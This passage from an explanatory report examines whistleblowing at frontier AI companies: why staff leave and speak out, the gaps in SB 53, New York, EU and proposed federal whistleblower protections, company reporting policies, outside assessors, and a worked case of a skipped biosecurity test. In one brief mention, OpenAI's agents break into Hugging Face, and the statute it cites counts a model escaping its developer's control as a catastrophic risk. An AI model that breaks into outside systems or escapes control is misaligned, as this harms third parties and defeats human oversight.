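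A complaint is more credible when people who leave later repeat it independently. Leike in 2024 and Robinson in 2026, who had held different jobs, both described a company that put its launches ahead of its safety work. But former employees also read each other's statements. Saunders complained about the "next new shiny product" a few weeks after Leike had used nearly the same phrase, and Robinson wrote that he agreed with other recently departed staff. Several such statements are therefore stronger evidence than one, but weaker than the same number made independently.

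### The leavers who say nothing

People who speak publicly after leaving are a small and unusual group, so their statements can exaggerate how common alarm is among leavers and still leave out most of those who are alarmed. Suppose that 200 people leave a company in a year and 40 of them are alarmed by what they saw. If ten of those 40 speak publicly, along with two of the other 160, then ten of the 12 speakers, or 83%, are alarmed, compared with 20% of all leavers. Readers would not hear from the other 30 alarmed people.

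Silence after leaving has too many possible causes to interpret. Some people who leave are content, and some are held back by shares and contracts. Others dislike publicity or think they can persuade former colleagues better in private. Sutskever's silence in 2024 fitted several of these explanations.

The number of departures is a poor test of the public warnings, because people leave for different reasons. Infobae counts at least 14 senior people who left OpenAI in 2026. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* names ten besides Robinson, including the chief operating officer, the chief revenue officer and the chief marketing officer. Only two of the ten had safety or ethics in their job titles, and a job title doesn't show why somebody left. The press also grouped Sharma's resignation with that of Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who left the same week. Hitzig's complaint was about advertising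 in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026).

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. Fortune (2024) named several who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. That is a very high rate of loss for any team. But the estimate comes from a critic, and it would be easier to interpret if compared with the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, whom rivals were also trying to hire.

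People still working at AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, including hundreds at OpenAI, according to Infobae. So the leavers' general worry is shared by people who have no resignation to justify. But the letter did not call any employer reckless, and it doesn't show how many other staff agreed but preferred not to sign.

No public survey appears to ask a representative sample of former lab employees why they left and whether they felt free to say why. Companies that hold exit interviews have some of the answers but don't normally publish them, and a departing employee who still owns shares may not tell the company the truth.

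## Whistleblower laws and company promises

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but an AI company can take a serious risk without clearly breaking any. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) give a hypothetical example in which a company's own tests show that users can get its new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, publicly misrepresents the test results and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a suitable charge after a disaster, but an employee fired for reporting the results to the government beforehand might have no legal remedy.

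Several American laws protect whistleblowers, but each has gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies that sell AI products, but only if they report securities fraud or similar violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers, but only by government employees. In California, where most of the frontier labs are, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company, as the Institute for Law & AI (2025) pointed out to the state's advisers. The section doesn't protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

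Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016 a federal statute has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

### The "Right to Warn" principles

The staff behind the open letter of June 2024 tried to fill the gap with promises from the companies. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

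1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff take their concerns to those bodies or to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

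The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that staff should not reveal more than they need to and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains how staff could reveal confidential information and still protect trade secrets. He counts as trade secrets only information that another organisation could use to copy a system. By that definition, an email in which a manager cancels a safety test is confidential but not a trade secret, because a rival couldn't use it to build a model.

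OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. It did not adopt the principles, and no frontier lab appears to have publicly adopted all four. The three labs with the best-known disputes have each done some of what the letter asked:

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
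|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Mostly: it dropped the clause and released most former staff | Mostly: it promised not to enforce such clauses against safety concerns | Partly: it promised not to enforce the clause against leavers, but still forbids disparagement by serving staff |
| 2. Anonymous route to board, regulators and an independent body | Partly: California requires an anonymous internal route | Partly, for the same reason | Partly, for the same reason |
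| 3. Open criticism | Partly: staff criticise it in public, but its October 2026 dismissals frightened some | Partly: a team leader publicly said it had no plan to control superintelligence | Little: the contracts of serving staff point the other way |
| 4. No retaliation for publishing as a last resort | No known promise | No known promise | No known promise |

Anthropic strengthened its promise on criticism in October 2024. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, to say that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by outside experts, faulted Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

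### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026, requires large AI companies to do part of what the letter asked, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly meet both conditions.

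California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its new protections only to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models or a press officer who reads the test results before launch probably doesn't qualify. The definition also doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

A covered employee can report two things. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without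 meaningful human supervision; or escape the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count, so the law wouldn't have helped the Google DeepMind staff who objected to the Pentagon's use of their models.

A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the law for protecting safety disclosures only above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. That threshold applies to reports of danger but not to reports of violations, which may be easier to make. SB 53 obliges a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, it has broken the law, and an employee can report this without showing how many people might die.

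She can take either kind of report to the state's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a manager above her, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish her for this or use a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent it. The statute doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside researchers, and it doesn't specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

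Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it must get a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. This gives staff the anonymous route to the board that the 2024 letter asked for, but no independent organisation has to see the reports.

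An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. She must show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. She can also ask for a quick order to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten her colleagues.

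This burden of proof matters because companies usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if she is, SB 53's favourable rules might not have helped her, because harm to children from an ordinary product is unlikely to fit the statute's narrow definition of a catastrophe. She would probably have needed to point to a law that had been broken.

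SB 53 also limits what companies can keep secret. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put these in a system card. It must also review its safety framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

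Some disclosures go only to the government. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including models the public may not know exist, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The public can't use California's records law to get these reports, or the reports that employees make to the Attorney General.

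The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish what the law requires, misleads the public about these risks, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of losing a later lawsuit probably deter such a company more than the penalty does.

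No employee appears to have publicly invoked SB 53's protections by early December 2026. Employees may still have used them privately, because reports can be anonymous or confidential. The Attorney General must publish anonymised figures on employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027.

### The European, New York and proposed federal rules

The European Union protects whistleblowers through a 2019 directive, which each member state has written into its own law. The directive covers breaches of the AI Act, as noted in *AI Companies* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies. It has applied explicitly to the Act since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

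The directive protects more people than SB 53, including former staff, contractors and job applicants. They may report to a regulator without telling their employer first. They may also go public if a regulator doesn't act in time (usually within three months), if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the regulator would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. The directive comes closest of the laws compared here to the letter's fourth principle.

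The EU whistleblower directive covers reports about breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats a law's purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may be a breach. But an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use a European country's employment law against an American employer. No one is publicly known to have used the directive over a frontier model.

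New York already protects employees who report dangers that break no law. Most state laws cover only reports of violations, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects current and former employees who reasonably believe that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law doesn't require a minimum number of potential deaths, and it isn't limited to staff who work on risk. Employees normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent. The law has applied to other industries for years, but there is no known case about a frontier model. It covers only people who work in New York, and most frontier lab staff work elsewhere.

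In May 2025, Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that would extend similar protection to the whole country. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company, whatever their job, who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security lapse that might let somebody steal an advanced system, or a company's failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own managers.

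An employee who won a case under the bill would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first. The bill doesn't mention shares, but it forbids discrimination after employment ends, which might cover a company that shuts a former employee out of tender offers. It offers no reward. The SEC, by comparison, has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since its reward programme began in 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold.

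Campaigners for the bill still want changes. AIWI (2026) objects to the words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could defend itself by arguing that it did respond. AIWI also wants the bill to cover violations of state law, since California, New York and other states are regulating AI faster than Congress. In a longer critique, AIWI asks for protection for people who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. Bullock and Arnold are more comfortable with the bill's limits, because an overly broad law might let a disgruntled employee hand important technical secrets to competitors.

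In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in early December. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

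### Company policies for raising concerns

Most people raise a problem internally before they go to anyone else, so a company's own policy usually determines what happens first. According to AIWI, three-quarters of those who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first reported internally.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy for giving little detail about how it protected staff, and for sending reports through OpenAI's legal team, which would defend the company if the person reporting sued. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy avoided part of this problem by letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it. It also promised a way to reach the board if the complaint was about that executive.

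In a company survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November, Anthropic said its general whistleblowing policy was not public but that it expected to share more soon. Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies. According to The Information, OpenAI later updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps, so Transformer's criticism may be out of date.

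The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored these policies in July 2025 and compared them with an international standard for whistleblowing systems, which it gave 8.35 out of 10. No company came close. The Future of Life Institute repeated the exercise in November:

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, November 2025 | Outside reporting | People covered | Access to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
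| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns are from November. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all got full marks for telling staff about outside channels and their right to use them without going to the company first. Their overall scores were still below 5, so their policies must have been much weaker in other respects.

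The large rises at Google and Anthropic don't prove that either company treated whistleblowers better. Anthropic scored 10 for the range of people its policy covered and 0 for access to the policy, so the scorers presumably relied on the company's description of a document outsiders couldn't read. AIWI cites a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three.

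By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's index described Meta's policy as reasonable in quality but undermined by the company's conduct. The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each an F. These grades also cover each company's legal structure, so they are only a rough guide to how it treats people who raise concerns.

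The scores don't measure what happens to people who use the policies. AIWI found that no major AI company published how many reports it received, how it resolved them, or how many whistleblowers later left. In a 2024 study, just over half of 70 Dutch companies did publish figures on their cases. Many of the current and former frontier lab staff AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system. One feared "subtle, indirect consequences" more than dismissal. A former employee said managers would automatically learn if someone took the whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns on this issue and does not give its sample size, so the interviews show that some staff distrust the system but not how many.

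When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. The request was modest, since a policy on who receives a complaint and how soon they must answer would not help a rival train a model.

### Third-party assessors

Outside assessors can learn what a company knows without any employee breaking a rule. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the researchers' report showed the public how large the attack was and how the agents had behaved, according to KJZZ. Employees who answer an assessor's questions with the company's permission don't have to decide whether to become whistleblowers.

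On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, but neither Musk's AI company SpaceXAI nor Google DeepMind announced a similar commitment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact for METR. OpenAI said in October that it was still completing contracts with assessors.

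On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. Participating companies commit to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors, and an independent committee to review the findings. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for breaking it.

Under all these arrangements, the company still chooses the assessors, decides which records they see and can end their access. Anthropic leaves the conclusions to the assessors, but it could in principle use its right to approve new assessors' reports to delay a damaging one. If a contract let the company remove trade secrets but required the assessor to publish within, say, 60 days, the company could protect its methods but couldn't suppress the findings.

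California began regulating AI assessors in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405 sets up one for registering AI auditors. Certification may help the public tell rigorous assessors from those that favor the developer. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties and to report how far those parties were involved, but it doesn't require developers to give them access.

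### A skipped test

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer in San Francisco learns that managers have released a model without running a planned test of whether it helps amateurs make a dangerous virus. The company's published framework promises to assess biological risk "where warranted". Managers say the previous model's results made a new test unnecessary, so it isn't clear that they broke any law.

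She knows that nobody has checked whether the model is dangerous, but she doesn't know that it is, because the test that would have supplied the evidence is missing. Her case is stronger if the previous model scored just below the company's limit and the new one is better at biology.

| Rule | Whom she may tell | What she must reasonably believe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A manager, a covered colleague who can act, the Attorney General or a federal authority | The model poses a catastrophic danger, or the company has broken SB 53 | Journalists and outside researchers |
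| California's section 1102.5 | Somebody in the company with power to act, or a government agency | The company has broken a law | A danger that is legal |
| New York's section 740, if she worked there | Normally the company first, then a public body | The company has broken a law, or there is a substantial and specific danger | Journalists and private safety groups |
| The EU directive, if she worked in Paris | The company or a regulator, then the public under certain conditions | The company has breached the AI Act or another EU law it covers | A danger that no EU law covers |
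| The proposed federal act | Her managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | The company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or has broken federal law | Everything until it passes, and journalists after that |

SB 53 covers her because assessing such risks is her job. The anonymous internal channel is the easiest place to start, since she needs only a good-faith belief to use it. But if only four people know the company skipped the test, her managers can easily guess who complained. If the company does nothing, she can go to the Attorney General. She would argue that the danger is real and that "where warranted" must cover a case where the previous model came so close to the limit. A court might disagree, but SB 53 requires only that she had reasonable cause for her belief.

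None of the American rules in the table protects her if she tells a newspaper or sends the planning documents to METR on her own initiative. But if METR already has embedded access and the company has told staff to answer its questions, she can tell METR about the test without leaking anything. For this to work, METR must ask the right question or the company must let staff volunteer information.

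The result changes if the system card states that the company completed its biological testing. That would probably be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, so she could report a fairly clear violation. An engineer on another team whom SB 53 doesn't cover could report it too, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a broken law. Staff can more easily report a false description of a company's safety work when the description is precise.

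If she had resigned the week before, SB 53 might not cover her, but the New York, European and proposed federal rules all include former staff. In Britain, section 43J would void any contract term that stopped her from making a protected disclosure.

### Promises and laws

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism within days of the first press report, and it matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators in an afternoon. California's protections came into force 19 months after the "Right to Warn" letter, and the federal bill has been pending since May 2025. Promises can also cover things that are hard to define in law, such as a culture in which people feel free to criticise the company, and they can give assessors much deeper access than any current American law requires.

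But the company that makes a promise also interprets it and can withdraw it. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. A company may have good reasons to change a pledge as the technology changes, but an employee who relied on the pledge when she decided to speak can't sue over the change.

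SB 53 combines the two approaches by letting each company write its own safety framework and then making it legally binding. A company can update its framework for new risks without waiting for legislators, but it has to justify material changes in public. The weakness is that a vague framework carries less legal risk for a company than a precise one. Staff can more easily report a breach of "We will run this test before every release" than of a promise to test "where warranted", because the company's lawyers can argue about what was warranted. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the tests themselves, so maintaining standards depends in large part on public criticism of vague frameworks.

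The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, on the grounds that these could expose trade secrets. But an analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, though it lists several industry groups among the bill's opponents. The trade secret argument is weaker against SB 53 than against the letter's fourth principle, because SB 53 protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, not to rivals or the press.

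Congress could still override the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, would require frontier developers to publish information, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. The original bill would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If a federal law replaced SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, staff in California could no longer report a broken framework as a violation of state law. Unless Congress also passed protections like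 Grassley's, many would again have to show that a dangerous decision was illegal before they could safely report it.
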